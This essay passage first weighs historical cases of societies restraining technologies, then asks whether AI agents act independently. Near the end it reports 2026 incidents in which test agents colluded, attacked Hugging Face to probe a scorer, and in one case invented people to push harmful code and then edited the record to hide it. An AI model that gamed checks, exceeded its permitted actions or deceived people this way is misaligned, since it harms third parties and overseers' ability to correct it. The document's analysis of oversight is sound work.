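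Independent operation was hardly an issue in the Middle Ages, because no abbot or town council was in charge of a device that chose its own actions. A striking clock could run for hours without anyone touching it, but it only repeated the movements its maker had built into it.

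## Earlier attempts to refuse, delay or restrict a technology

Medieval attempts to hold back a technology had mixed results. An abbot got rid of a windmill in 1191, but a pope failed to get rid of the crossbow. Later attempts have been equally mixed, and writers disagree about what they prove. Barnett and colleagues conclude from them that refusal fails when a technology offers a quick and overwhelming advantage. Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, is more hopeful. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), he argues that states have held back from promising technologies more often than their interests would suggest.

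### What a fair test needs

To test whether societies can turn down a useful technology, a case must involve a technology that was feasible and that somebody wanted, and people must have deliberately held back from it for a long time.

Many familiar examples fail at least one of these conditions. Weavers did without the flying shuttle for about five thousand years before 1733 because nobody had thought of it. Drago mentions Roman concrete, but later builders lost the recipe rather than rejecting it. In England, investors ignored mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima. Nobody built it, but it had no obvious military use.

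Maas also lists the electric car, which in the 1900s had as large a share of the American market as the petrol car. He attributes its decline to buyers who thought petrol cars more masculine and better for touring. But the batteries of the time gave a short range, and many buyers may simply have wanted to travel further.

Restrictions on a technology also differ in who has to give it up. When Britain banned the export of textile machines, Parliament was trying to keep an advantage for Britain, and British mill owners could still use the machines. A censor who licenses printers accepts the press but wants to control which books it prints. The failure of either policy is only weak evidence that people cannot refuse a technology for themselves.

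### Why restraint is easy to miss

People remember terrible weapons and failed treaties, but weapons that nobody built get little attention. Maas thinks this makes restraint look rarer than it is. Suppose that governments seriously consider 200 new weapons, build 100 and abandon 100. If historians hear about every weapon that governments built but only one in five of those they abandoned, they will know of 120 weapons, 20 of them abandoned. The rate of restraint will then seem to be 17%, when it is actually 50%.

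Maas finds cases in which governments dropped projects because of a treaty, public pressure or a quarrel between departments. People may misread the records, even when they survive, because they tend to assume that a government dropped a project because it would never have worked, and that the government would otherwise have raced ahead. Maas accepts that this is sometimes true.

Maas's own method has the opposite bias. He has collected about 160 possible cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, and says many need further study. One is Project Westford, an American plan to reflect radio signals off a belt of copper needles in space. The United States dropped the idea only after it had put the needles into orbit in 1963. The list also cannot show how often restraint succeeds, because it leaves out the attempts that failed.

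### Censors and the printing press

On 18 October 1534 Parisians found posters across the city attacking the Catholic mass, and somebody fixed a copy to the door of the king's bedchamber at Amboise. *Melanchthon's Attempt at Conciliation, and the Year of the Placards*, a chapter on the French Reformation, explains that the authorities were watching the Paris presses closely, so the protesters had apparently used a press in Switzerland. On 13 January 1535 Francis I banned all printing. He soon withdrew the edict, which could not have stopped posters printed abroad.

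Catholic rulers were more successful when they banned particular authors. Becker, Pino and Vidal Robert (2022), in *The unintended consequences of censorship*, studied the Index of Forbidden Books, which the pope and local authorities issued in various editions during the sixteenth century. Using a catalogue of books printed between 1450 and 1650, they compared banned authors with uncensored ones in the decades before and after each local edition. Printers produced fewer works by an author after he was listed. The drop was larger in cities close to where the list was issued, and in areas where many towns had saints' names, which the economists used as a rough sign of piety.

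Some of this drop may not be real, because printers could leave a banned author's name off the title page. Readers could also buy smuggled copies. Still, the study weakens the claim by Barnett and colleagues that Catholic monarchies tried to curtail Protestantism by controlling the press and failed. Protestantism survived in much of northern Europe, but Becker and colleagues conclude that the Church largely succeeded in suppressing dissent where its authority was strong.

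Censorship also put cities at a disadvantage. German cities that defied the Index attracted more famous people, judging by where those people were born and died, and Becker and colleagues believe the newcomers helped them grow. The defiant cities may have had other attractions, such as trade, so the Index may not explain the whole difference. Still, one would expect such a disadvantage if competition between cities favored a free press, and many Catholic cities put up with it for generations.

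### Did the sultans ban printing?

Nobody has found the decrees in which, according to many historians, Sultan Bayezid II banned printing on pain of death in the 1480s and his son Selim I renewed the ban in 1515. Schwartz (2017), in *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?*, calls the story a rumour that began in early modern Europe. Pearse (2009), in the blog post *Printing banned by Islam?*, which he later updated with Schwartz's findings, reports that she traced it to André Thevet, a French friar who published it in 1584. İstanbul Tarihi's *The Printing Presses of Istanbul (1453-1839)* also calls the claim unfounded.

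The earliest surviving decree on the subject protects the trade in printed books. In 1588, Murad III explicitly allowed two Italian merchants to import books printed in Arabic (Leber, 2025, *Dealing with Printing in Sixteenth-Century Constantinople*). The decree orders officials to stop people from seizing the merchants' goods without paying a fair price.

Pearse nevertheless thinks there was a ban in practice, and he has some evidence. One sixteenth-century French traveller reported that Jewish exiles from Spain and Portugal printed in Hebrew, Greek and other languages but could not get permission to print in Turkish or Arabic. Luigi Marsigli, an Italian soldier and scholar who had lived among the Ottomans, denied that any prohibition existed. He said the Turks refused offers to introduce printing because they wanted to protect the livelihoods of copyists. His estimate of 90,000 copyists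 in Istanbul is surely too high, but a refusal on these grounds would be deliberate restraint even without a decree.

In 1727 Ahmed III permitted Ibrahim Müteferrika, a Hungarian convert to Islam, to run a press. Müteferrika could print dictionaries and books on subjects such as history and astronomy, but not religious law, theology or commentaries on the Koran. He produced fewer than twenty titles before he died in 1747. Ayalon, in *The Arabic Print Revolution*, dates the real start of Turkish and Arabic printing in the Ottoman Empire to the nineteenth century. The small amount of printing in the decades after 1727 suggests that the lack of permission had not been the main obstacle.

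Titleman, in *Mobility, Change, and A Shared History*, lists historians' other explanations, including weak demand and the difficulty of printing Arabic script. Başaran (2023), in *Reconsidering the Role of Ulema and Scribal Actors in the Ottoman Transition*, shows that the groups usually blamed for obstructing printing also helped it. Religious scholars checked Müteferrika's texts, senior judges revived the press after his death, and calligraphers later helped to make printed books attractive to readers used to manuscripts. The Ottoman case is therefore poor evidence for either side, because it is unclear how many people wanted printed books or how much anyone held printers back.

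### Did Japan give up the gun?

Portuguese traders brought matchlock guns to Japan in 1543, and Japanese smiths were soon making their own. At Nagashino in 1575, gunners helped Oda Nobunaga destroy a famous cavalry army. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), the American writer Noel Perrin argued that the Japanese then went back to the sword, a reversal most people think impossible. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603, confined gunmaking to a few places and ordered fewer and fewer guns. Perrin thought they could do so partly because Japan was hard to invade and partly because the samurai despised a weapon that let a peasant kill a trained swordsman.

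Specialists on Japan disputed much of this. Conrad Totman criticized the book soon after it appeared, and in 2009 David Howell wrote that guns remained common in the countryside, where farmers used them to protect crops from boar and deer. Feudal lords also kept guns in their arsenals and employed gunnery teachers. Maas's phrase "a 250-year Tokugawa Shogunate firearms ban" is therefore wrong.

The shoguns controlled guns but did not abolish them, and Japanese guns improved very little for two centuries. After a large rebellion ended in 1638, Japan had no major war until the nineteenth century, so nobody suffered for having old weapons. That changed when American warships arrived in 1853, and by the civil war of 1868 both sides used imported rifles. Dafoe's thesis implies this pattern, in which weapons change little during a long peace and are replaced once a military threat appears.

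### The Luddites and the machines that got away

The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1816. Many of them had spent their lives working with machines, though people now use their name for anyone who dislikes technology. In Nottinghamshire, they smashed knitting frames of a type that was already about two hundred years old. They objected to employers who used wide frames to make shoddy stockings and who hired people without an apprenticeship. The croppers of Yorkshire, who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth with heavy shears, did want to stop the shearing frame, because it could do their job.

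The law had partly supported the croppers until 1809, when Parliament repealed a Tudor statute banning the gig mill, a machine that raised the surface of the cloth before shearing. In 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking a capital crime, and the government sent thousands of soldiers to the textile districts. In January 1813 judges at York sentenced seventeen men to death. As workers without votes, the Luddites could not stop machines that their employers and the government wanted. Their defeat leaves open what would have happened if Parliament had enforced the old statute.

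Farm labourers had more success against threshing machines, which they destroyed in large numbers in 1830. The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé found that the machines did not return on the old scale for some time. Southern England had plenty of cheap labour in winter, so a farmer gained little from a threshing machine and risked having his barn burned down. The case fits Barnett and colleagues' rule well.

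Barnett and colleagues place the British ban on exporting machinery in the early nineteenth century, but Parliament had banned the export of important textile machines in 1774 and had restricted the emigration of skilled workers even earlier. In 1789 Samuel Slater, a former apprentice in an English cotton mill, sailed to America having memorized the designs. He had a spinning mill running in Rhode Island by the end of 1790. Parliament let skilled workers leave freely from 1824 and ended the ban on machines in 1843. The ban may have slowed Britain's competitors, but it did not stop them.

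### The bomb and the reactor

Barnett and colleagues treat nuclear weapons as the real test, and these weapons did spread to several countries despite efforts to prevent it. But fewer states have them today than President Kennedy feared in 1963, when he thought fifteen to twenty-five countries might have the bomb by the 1970s. Only nine have it now. Maas counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered. If those nine states' programmes are among them, at least 70% ended without a lasting arsenal.

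These states had different reasons for stopping. Sweden, which belonged to no alliance, gave up its plans at about the time it signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. South Korea and Taiwan stopped under American pressure. South Africa built six bombs and then took them apart. Many other countries never started, and some of those rely on an ally's weapons. Germany, for example, has arguably not given up nuclear deterrence, because the United States provides it, but this means that a country can sometimes find a substitute even for nuclear weapons of its own.

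Restraint could also be risky. Ukraine handed over the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s, and Russia invaded it in 2014 and again in 2022. Ukraine never had the launch codes, so nobody knows whether keeping the warheads would have prevented the invasions, but many Ukrainians now regret giving them up.

Governments have treated nuclear power differently. Austria finished a reactor and then voted in 1978, by 50.5% to 49.5%, never to switch it on. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, while France still gets most of its electricity from nuclear power. Barnett and colleagues write that Americans "nearly ended" nuclear power, which is an exaggeration, since reactors produce almost a fifth of American electricity. They are right that coal and other substitutes made restraint easier. But American utilities cancelled many reactors in the 1970s and 1980s because costs had soared and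 demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected, so not all the missing reactors are the result of deliberate restraint.

### Airliners, clones and codes

In March 1971 the US Congress stopped paying for a supersonic airliner that Boeing was developing. Opponents had complained about the cost and the noise, and in 1973 the government banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over land. Britain and France went ahead with Concorde, which crossed the Atlantic in about half the usual time. But it carried only about a hundred passengers and burned a lot of fuel, so few airlines wanted it. The last Concordes retired in 2003. The ban over land removed many of the best routes, but Concorde might well have failed without it. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the aviation regulator to lift the ban.

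Human cloning comes closer to deliberate refusal. After Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, many countries passed laws against cloning a person, and no one has proved that it has happened. Barnett and colleagues call this an apparent counterexample to their rule, but say that cloning became feasible only about a generation ago. That may overstate how feasible it is. In 2018 Chinese scientists reported cloning two healthy monkeys, but they had needed 79 embryos to do it. A doctor who tried this with people would cause many miscarriages and probably some deaths, which is a strong reason not to try even where no law forbids it. It is also unclear who wants a clone enough to take the risk.

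Strong encryption was feasible in the early 1990s, and plenty of people wanted it, but the US government classed encryption software as a munition, so exporting it required a licence. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP, and copies soon appeared abroad. Barnett and colleagues say that the government prosecuted developers, but it investigated Zimmermann for about three years and never charged him. In 1993 the government also proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while letting officials with a warrant listen in, but hardly anybody bought it.

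By 2000 the government had dropped most of its export limits on encryption, partly because the software was easy to copy. American companies had also complained that they were losing sales to foreign rivals, and a federal appeals court ruled in 1999 that the export rules violated freedom of speech. Like the British Parliament with its spinning machines, the government had wanted to keep the technology and limit other people's access to it.

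| Case | Dates | Advantage forgone | Means of restraint | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Printing in Catholic Europe** | 1535 French ban; local Indexes from the 1540s | Sales of forbidden books; new ideas | Royal edict; lists of banned authors | French ban soon withdrawn; fewer editions of listed authors |
| **Printing in Turkish and Arabic** | Before 1727 | Cheaper books | No proven decree; perhaps refusal of permission | Little printing until the nineteenth century |
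| **Guns in Japan** | Early 1600s to 1850s | Better weapons | Control of gunmakers | Guns still common, but little improved until foreign ships came |
| **Luddites** | 1811–1816 | Cheaper cloth | Machine-breaking | Defeat by soldiers and courts |
| **British machinery exports** | 1774–1843 | Foreign sales, in return for a lead over rivals | Export ban; limits on emigration | Designs and workers reached rivals |
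| **Nuclear weapons** | Treaty of 1968 onwards | Deterrence of stronger enemies | Treaty, inspections, alliances, pressure | Nine nuclear states; most programmes ended |
| **Nuclear power** | 1970s onwards | Steady electricity without burning fuel | Votes, safety rules, closures | Large differences between countries |
| **Supersonic airliners** | 1971 onwards | Flights in half the time | End of US funding; ban over land | No passenger service since 2003 |
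| **Human cloning** | 1997 onwards | Unclear | National laws; medical ethics | No proven case |
| **Strong encryption** | 1991–2000 | Secure business and private messages | Export licences; Clipper chip | Government gave up most limits |

### Do old cases count?

A determinist might dismiss the Ottoman and Japanese cases because both societies were premodern, and Heilbroner's restriction of determinism to market economies gives this objection some support. Maas answers it in *No True Scotland*, an essay on the blog criticalmaas. The title refers to the "no true Scotsman" fallacy, in which someone defends a generalization by declaring that any counterexample doesn't count. Maas thinks people do this with history when they decide that a society that took an unusual path was not really a technological one.

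He considers and rejects five ways of drawing the line. Counting only societies with monuments, roads and armies makes it circular to say that all civilizations develop such things. Judging a society by its surviving art favours people who built in stone. In the second century the Kushans, who ruled parts of Central and South Asia, built wooden towers at what is now Peshawar that may have been over 400 feet tall, but lightning eventually burned them down completely. Counting only humane societies would exclude many inventive but brutal ones. Counting only those that survived their rivals ignores the empires that fell to peoples with simpler tools.

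Maas takes the fifth test more seriously. Under this test, a society counts only if its inventions led towards the industrial revolution. He answers that historians do not agree on what caused that revolution, so they cannot say which earlier inventions mattered to it. He adds that slower change can be an advantage, because a historian can follow the effects of one invention before the next arrives.

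Maas is right that nobody should dismiss a case merely because it is old. But an old case can count as evidence without deserving full weight, and he accepts that we can usually learn more about our own society from recent ones. For restraint, the important difference between past and present is how quickly a rival can take advantage of it. The shoguns could neglect their guns for two centuries, but a large state that did so today would be in danger within a few years.

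### Does the rule explain away its exceptions?

Barnett and colleagues' rule fits most of these cases. Spinning machines and encryption offered large and immediate gains, and the attempts to contain them failed. Cloning and supersonic flight offered less, and people have largely done without them. Japan neglected its guns while they brought little advantage and bought new ones when that changed.

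Nuclear weapons fit the rule only if it means that nobody can stop a powerful technology from appearing somewhere, and a single country with a single bomb would be enough to confirm that. Barnett and colleagues need a stronger rule for their argument about AI, because they say that any nation that refuses AI will quickly fall far behind. Nuclear weapons are a counterexample to the stronger rule, since Germany, Japan and Sweden do not have them and are among the richest countries in the world.

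Drago's complaint that the rule is impossible to refute is justified if the rule's defenders judge a technology's advantage by whether people adopted it. It is fairer to judge the advantage by what informed people expected at the time. In the early 1970s American officials expected about a thousand nuclear reactors by 2000, but the country had only about a hundred. Before Congress acted, forecasters had predicted sales of several hundred supersonic airliners. Given those expectations, someone applying the rule would have bet on both technologies. The rule's defenders can fairly answer that everyone already knew about coal and ordinary jets. They have no such answer for cloning. If its benefits really are decades away, the case cannot count for or against the rule until then.

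The rule's main weakness is that it considers only the size and speed of the advantage. A nuclear weapon gives a state far more military power than an encryption program does, yet good encryption spread around the world in about ten years, while only nine states have the bomb after eighty. The difference depends mostly on how easily others can detect and stop the people who want the technology. A bomb requires rare materials and large plants that inspectors can visit, whereas Slater memorized the design of a cotton mill and anyone could copy PGP onto a disk. This agrees with the game between two states, in which the gain from being the only one to adopt a weapon mattered only in comparison with the penalty. Ten cases are too few to prove this explanation, especially since Barnett and colleagues picked several of them to support their own argument.

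According to Maas, states also found it easier to stop when a technology needed many years of work before it brought in any money, when one institution controlled the whole project, or when the public disliked it. In 2022 he judged these conditions weaker or missing in the case of AI. He therefore regards restraint as a backup strategy and does not claim it would be easy.

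## Whether AI systems act for themselves in a way earlier tools did not

A government can keep a spinning machine or an encryption program out of use only by stopping the people who want to use it. A machine that picks its own actions creates a further problem because even the people running it may not know what it will do next. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that such machines could act faster than their makers could correct them.

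### Wiener's warning

Wiener was arguing against the common reassurance that nothing can come out of a machine except what people put into it. Ada Lovelace had written much the same in 1843 about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. The linguist Emily Bender quotes Lovelace's remark that the engine could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform" in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

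Wiener's counterexample was a checkers program developed at IBM. Such programs scored each possible move by adding up weighted features, such as pieces gained and freedom of movement. A learning program periodically reviewed past games and adjusted the weights to match those associated with winning.

Suppose the program starts with a weight of 10 for a piece and 1 for each move open to it. A capture that gains one piece but closes off four moves scores 10 − 4 = 6, so the program makes it. If experience changes the weights to 6 and 3, the same capture scores 6 − 12 = −6, and the program doesn't make it. The programmer wrote the list of features and the rule for changing the weights, but he never decided to refuse that capture. Wiener reported that after ten to twenty hours of play and training, such a program could beat the man who wrote it.

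Lovelace's defenders can reply that the programmer ordered the machine to learn, which is true but does not help him predict its next move. A better reply is that the program's originality was narrow. It could not add a feature to the list, and it played endgames clumsily because it used the same strategy from start to finish.

Wiener accepted that people might always be able to work out eventually why a machine had done something, but he worried that they would do so too late. He compared the operators of a fast machine to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because he gets no information about the position of his limbs. The operators may likewise have a working switch and not know that they need to use it.

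On 1 August 2012, a faulty installation caused trading software at the American stockbroker Knight Capital to flood the market with orders. The firm lost about $460 million in 45 minutes. Its staff could change the software at any time, but they did not know what was wrong, and one attempted repair removed the good code and made the losses worse.

Wiener also warned that if people cannot interrupt a machine in time, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he cannot sell the bottles. He also imagined a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war by playing war games. If the scoring leaves out national survival, the machine may win on points while destroying the country.

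The bottle factory is slow by a computer's standards, and the owner could have saved himself by looking in his warehouse. Speed matters because it affects how much harm a machine can do before somebody finds out, but that also depends on how closely people watch the machine.

### Four machines compared

Independent operation comes in degrees, and some old machines had a little of it.

| Machine | Who sets the goal | Who picks the steps | Who can interrupt it |
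|---|---|---|---|
| **Watermill** | The miller | The millwright, who fixed the movements | The miller, by shutting off the water |
| **Thermostat** | Whoever sets the temperature | The device, from two options its maker provided | Anyone who can reach it |
| **Trading program** | The firm | The program, from the kinds of order it can send | The firm or the exchange, perhaps after heavy losses |
| **AI agent** | The user, in addition to tendencies the model acquired in training | The model, including steps nobody listed | The operator, if somebody notices in time |

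A thermostat switches the heating on automatically. In 1745 an English blacksmith patented a fantail for windmills, a small wheel that kept the sails facing the wind without the miller's help. Each device adjusted only one thing, so it could not surprise its owner much.

A trading program can surprise its owner, as Knight Capital found, but everything it does is an order to buy or sell. The firm can therefore limit the size and number of orders, and an exchange can suspend trading in a share whose price moves too far. An AI agent writes messages and computer code, so it can attempt most things a person could do at a keyboard, and nobody can list all these actions beforehand and check each one.

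The table shows less change in who sets the goal. A person gives an AI agent its task, just as a miller decides to grind wheat. However, developers train an AI model by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. This is Wiener's checkers method on a much larger scale. The resulting model may pursue a task in ways the developers never considered.

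### Agent or tool

The Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari thinks AI differs in kind from all earlier technology. In 2023 he called it "the first tool in history that can make decisions by itself", as Fortune (2023) reported, and pointed out that a human, not the atom bomb, decided to bomb Hiroshima. In a January 2026 talk at Davos, transcribed in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), he instead called AI an agent, comparing it to a knife that could decide for itself whether to cut salad or commit murder.

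The claim that AI is the first technology to make decisions depends on what counts as a decision. If a thermostat decides when to turn on the heating, AI is not the first. If a decision requires weighing reasons, it is not obvious that AI systems make any. Harari gives a better example in *Artificial Intelligence*, a guest post for a bookseller. AI can write a new commentary on the Bible, while Gutenberg's press could only copy the text. This is a real difference in what the machine produces, but it is weaker evidence that the machine acts independently, since a chatbot writes a commentary when somebody asks for one.

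Anoush Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, disputes Harari's view. Her essay appeared on the website of the Oxford Internet Institute, where she is a visiting fellow. She holds that an agent acts with forethought and intention, monitors and adjusts its own conduct, and reflects on itself, and that machines currently do none of this. She argues that calling AI an agent takes agency away from people and credits it to machines, when it belongs to those who design and control the machines. Mowshowitz made a similar complaint about people who blame technology for their own decisions.

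Margaryan also writes that AI "should remain firmly under human control", but this is a recommendation, and someone who thinks AI agents are already escaping human control could agree with it. To show that AI is a tool, she would need evidence that people do control what it does. Her definition of agency does not provide that evidence, since a horse might also fail to meet it and a rider still has to allow for what the horse may do.

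*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) compares large AI models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use information that other people have gathered. A market price sums up what thousands of buyers and sellers know, and a language model sums up the patterns in an enormous body of human writing. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is therefore indirectly drawing on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote. Farrell and colleagues think people mistake the model for an agent for much the same reason they talk about markets and states as if they were persons.

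This is a good account of where a model's abilities come from. It is less reassuring about control than it may seem, because a market can crash even if no trader wants it to. Farrell and colleagues say that central banks reduced the economy to a few key variables and so missed the housing instability that led to the 2008 crisis. If large models resemble markets, people could lose control of them even if the models have no intentions.

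Farrell and colleagues were also writing about models, which on their own turn one piece of text into another. An AI agent combines a model with a program that prompts the model for an action, such as opening a file, then carries it out, returns the result to the model and prompts it for the next action, often hundreds of times. The *Science* article allows that future systems might be more like intelligent agents but says that large models are not. Two of its four writers, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, repeated the argument in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, where they call it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. Salvaggio (2026), another critic of the industry, writes in *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI* that anyone thinking critically about language models now faces a more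 complex challenge, since companies sell agents as systems that build things.

Much of this dispute is about the word "agent". A system can select its own actions, which is all that independent operation requires, without having intentions in Margaryan's sense. Companies also choose how independently their systems operate. A firm can sell the same model as a chatbot that waits for each question or as an agent that works unattended all weekend. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) want governments and businesses to prioritise tool-like systems over agents, which makes sense only if the choice is still open. Bender argues that "artificial intelligence" has never named a coherent set of technologies, since programs that predict the shapes of proteins have little in common with programs that write text. If she is right, "AI is an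 agent" is another example of reification. It is more useful to examine what particular systems have done than to ask whether AI in general is an agent.

### Two cases from July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an AI agent must break into software through a specified weakness and retrieve data as proof. Some of its agents ended up attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI let in three outside investigators, two from the testing organization METR and one from Redwood Research, for a total of six days. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes what the agents did between 7 and 13 July.

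OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Many of the agents had, by mistake, been given impossible tasks, because the weakness they were supposed to use could not get them into the software. The agents soon worked out how to produce the right answer without doing the exercise, but they expected an automatic scorer to read the record of their work and reject it. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. As far as the researchers know, OpenAI had never built the check that the agents were trying to get round.

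Words such as "motive" and "expect" refer here to the reasoning that the agents wrote out as they worked. This reasoning is useful evidence, but it may not fully explain a model's behaviour. The investigators also note that they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to help read about 1,300 very long transcripts. They add that OpenAI set the scope of the inquiry and could remove confidential information, but say that nothing important to their conclusions is missing except where they note it.

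The second case came from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), it set seven models a computer-security challenge in a simulated network and ran the challenge 122 times. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions. Subtracting the one GPT-5.6 Sol run from the total gives the following breakdown:

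| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mythos 5 (Anthropic)** | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI)** | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| **Five other models** | 44 | 0 | 0 |

That is 21% of the runs with Mythos 5 and 3% of those with GPT-5.6 Sol. These percentages are not reliable estimates of how often the models misbehave, because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

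In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity so that the activity looked harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI tested the agents under unusual conditions, with internet access and without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not succeed without going beyond the task. The mistake cannot be the whole explanation, since agents sometimes behaved this way when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly. AISI is also unsure when the agents recognized that they were dealing with real people rather than part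 of the test.

A second testing group published further cases of similar behaviour on the same day as AISI, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). METR has collected 44 incidents in which AI agents went against what their users wanted, escaped from a test environment or made up results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Calculating a rate from such incidents would also require the number of times agents did as they were told, which must be very large.

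### Choosing steps, disobeying and having ends

The agents chose their own steps. Nobody at OpenAI told them to attack Hugging Face, and nobody at AISI told an agent to invent people. No programmer had specified these actions in advance, as one would have for a numerically controlled lathe. The agents also made different choices. One declined to join the attack because it judged the plan malicious, according to a passage quoted in an online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

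It is less clear whether the agents disobeyed. AISI never instructed its agents to deceive anyone, but it also had not told them to stay off the internet or leave real people alone, because it assumed that models trained to behave well did not need such instructions. A private detective who burgles a house to solve a case has done something wrong even if his client never mentioned burglary, but he has not defied an order. The Hugging Face attack is closer to disobedience, because agents joined it after recognizing that it was outside their assigned task. In both cases, the agents pursued their task too far rather than refusing it.

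There is no good evidence that the agents had goals of their own. Both reports trace the behaviour to the assigned task. In a short summary of the full report, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, and that their efforts to disguise their cheating were aimed at the scorer. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) calls this "genie behavior", after the spirits in stories who grant a wish in a way the wisher never wanted. Wiener used the same stories in 1960, along with the tale of the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom keeps fetching water until it nearly drowns him. Philosophy Now's *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari* notes that Harari retells that tale in his book.

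This explanation fits less well with the fact that some agents ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. An agent optimizing only for its own score would not do that. The model may not have distinguished sharply between its own run and those of other copies, or cooperation may have led to higher scores in training. The second explanation is possible because Greenblatt relays OpenAI's statement that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May, but the investigators did not examine that period.

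Nearly everything a model does comes from training in some sense, as everything a person does comes from genes and experience, so a more useful test is whether anybody chose the end. OpenAI wanted its agents to do the exercises, but some of them tried to get a passing score by any means, even on exercises that nobody could do. Seymour Melman's objection, that people can be captives only of other people, covers purposes that somebody holds. Nobody at OpenAI held the purpose of getting a passing score by any means, although the agents' training probably produced it. These agents are a limited version of a machine with ends that neither its maker nor its user chose. The checkers program never came close to that, because its programmer wanted it to win.

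METR wants outside experts to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse their training data. Until they do, the link between training and the July attack remains a reasonable inference.

The two cases also support Wiener's comparison with ataxia. AISI contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company did not establish that its agents had probably carried out the attack until 20 July, a week after it ended. People at both organizations could have switched the agents off at any time if they had known what the agents were doing.

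### Does AI now build AI?

If AI systems did the research that produced their successors, they might go from operating independently to directing their own development. O'Neill and colleagues write that no previous technology has been able to accelerate its own development autonomously. The claim depends on the word "autonomously", because engineers have long used lathes to make parts for better lathes and computers to help design faster computers, but people did the designing.

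In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that its Claude models "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, though still under human supervision. Anthropic noted that its own models made the ratings, so the figure depends on the judgement of the systems it describes. It would be more convincing if compared with ratings by people who had not seen the models' ratings. The rise since February is harder to dismiss than the exact figure, unless the models' ratings became more lenient over those six months.

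Anthropic did not find a sustained doubling of its pace, and simple arithmetic shows why a 26% share need not produce one. If AI does a share *s* of the work at *k* times human speed and the rest takes as long as before, the whole goes faster by a factor of

1 / [(1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*].

With *s* = 0.26 and *k* = 5, research goes about 1.26 times as fast. Even if AI did its share instantly, research would go only 1 / 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. To double the pace, AI would have to do half the work instantly. The calculation is rough because AI may also speed up the work that people lead, and some of the work it leads may be experiments that nobody would otherwise have bothered to run.

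AI could also speed up AI research without setting off a runaway process. Suppose researchers make AI 10% better, and each improvement helps them find another that is *r* times as large. If *r* is 0.3, the improvements are 10%, 3%, 0.9% and so on, and the feedback dies out after a total gain of about 14%. If *r* is 1.2, the improvements are 10%, 12%, 14.4% and keep growing. Experiments need expensive chips and take time to run, and each improvement may be harder to find than the last, all of which could hold *r* down. We can't infer *r* from the share of research that AI leads, because that share could reach 90% while each improvement still led to a smaller one.

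*r* also depends on what people do. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička (2026) criticizes a model in which AI improves itself until progress becomes explosive. The model's creators say it "operates under the assumption of no external disruptions" apart from limited resources. He thinks this is unrealistic because governments, workers and the public would react long before the process was complete. The pauses in training that OpenAI announced after the July attack were an interruption of this kind, and they came from inside the industry.

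Wiener's problem of speed could return in the supervision of AI systems. If Claude can finish an experiment in an hour and a researcher needs a day to check it properly, Claude could run eight experiments in a working day for every one the researcher checks. The company must then slow Claude down, hire more people, trust results that nobody has examined, or have another AI system do the checking, as the investigators at OpenAI did with their transcripts.

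## Whether anyone is steering the development of AI

A company that slows its AI research until people can check the results may fall behind one that doesn't. If fear of falling behind keeps every company and government from slowing down, people could lose their say over the course of AI without anyone planning it or any AI system seeking power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains how this might happen.

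### What governments and firms need from people

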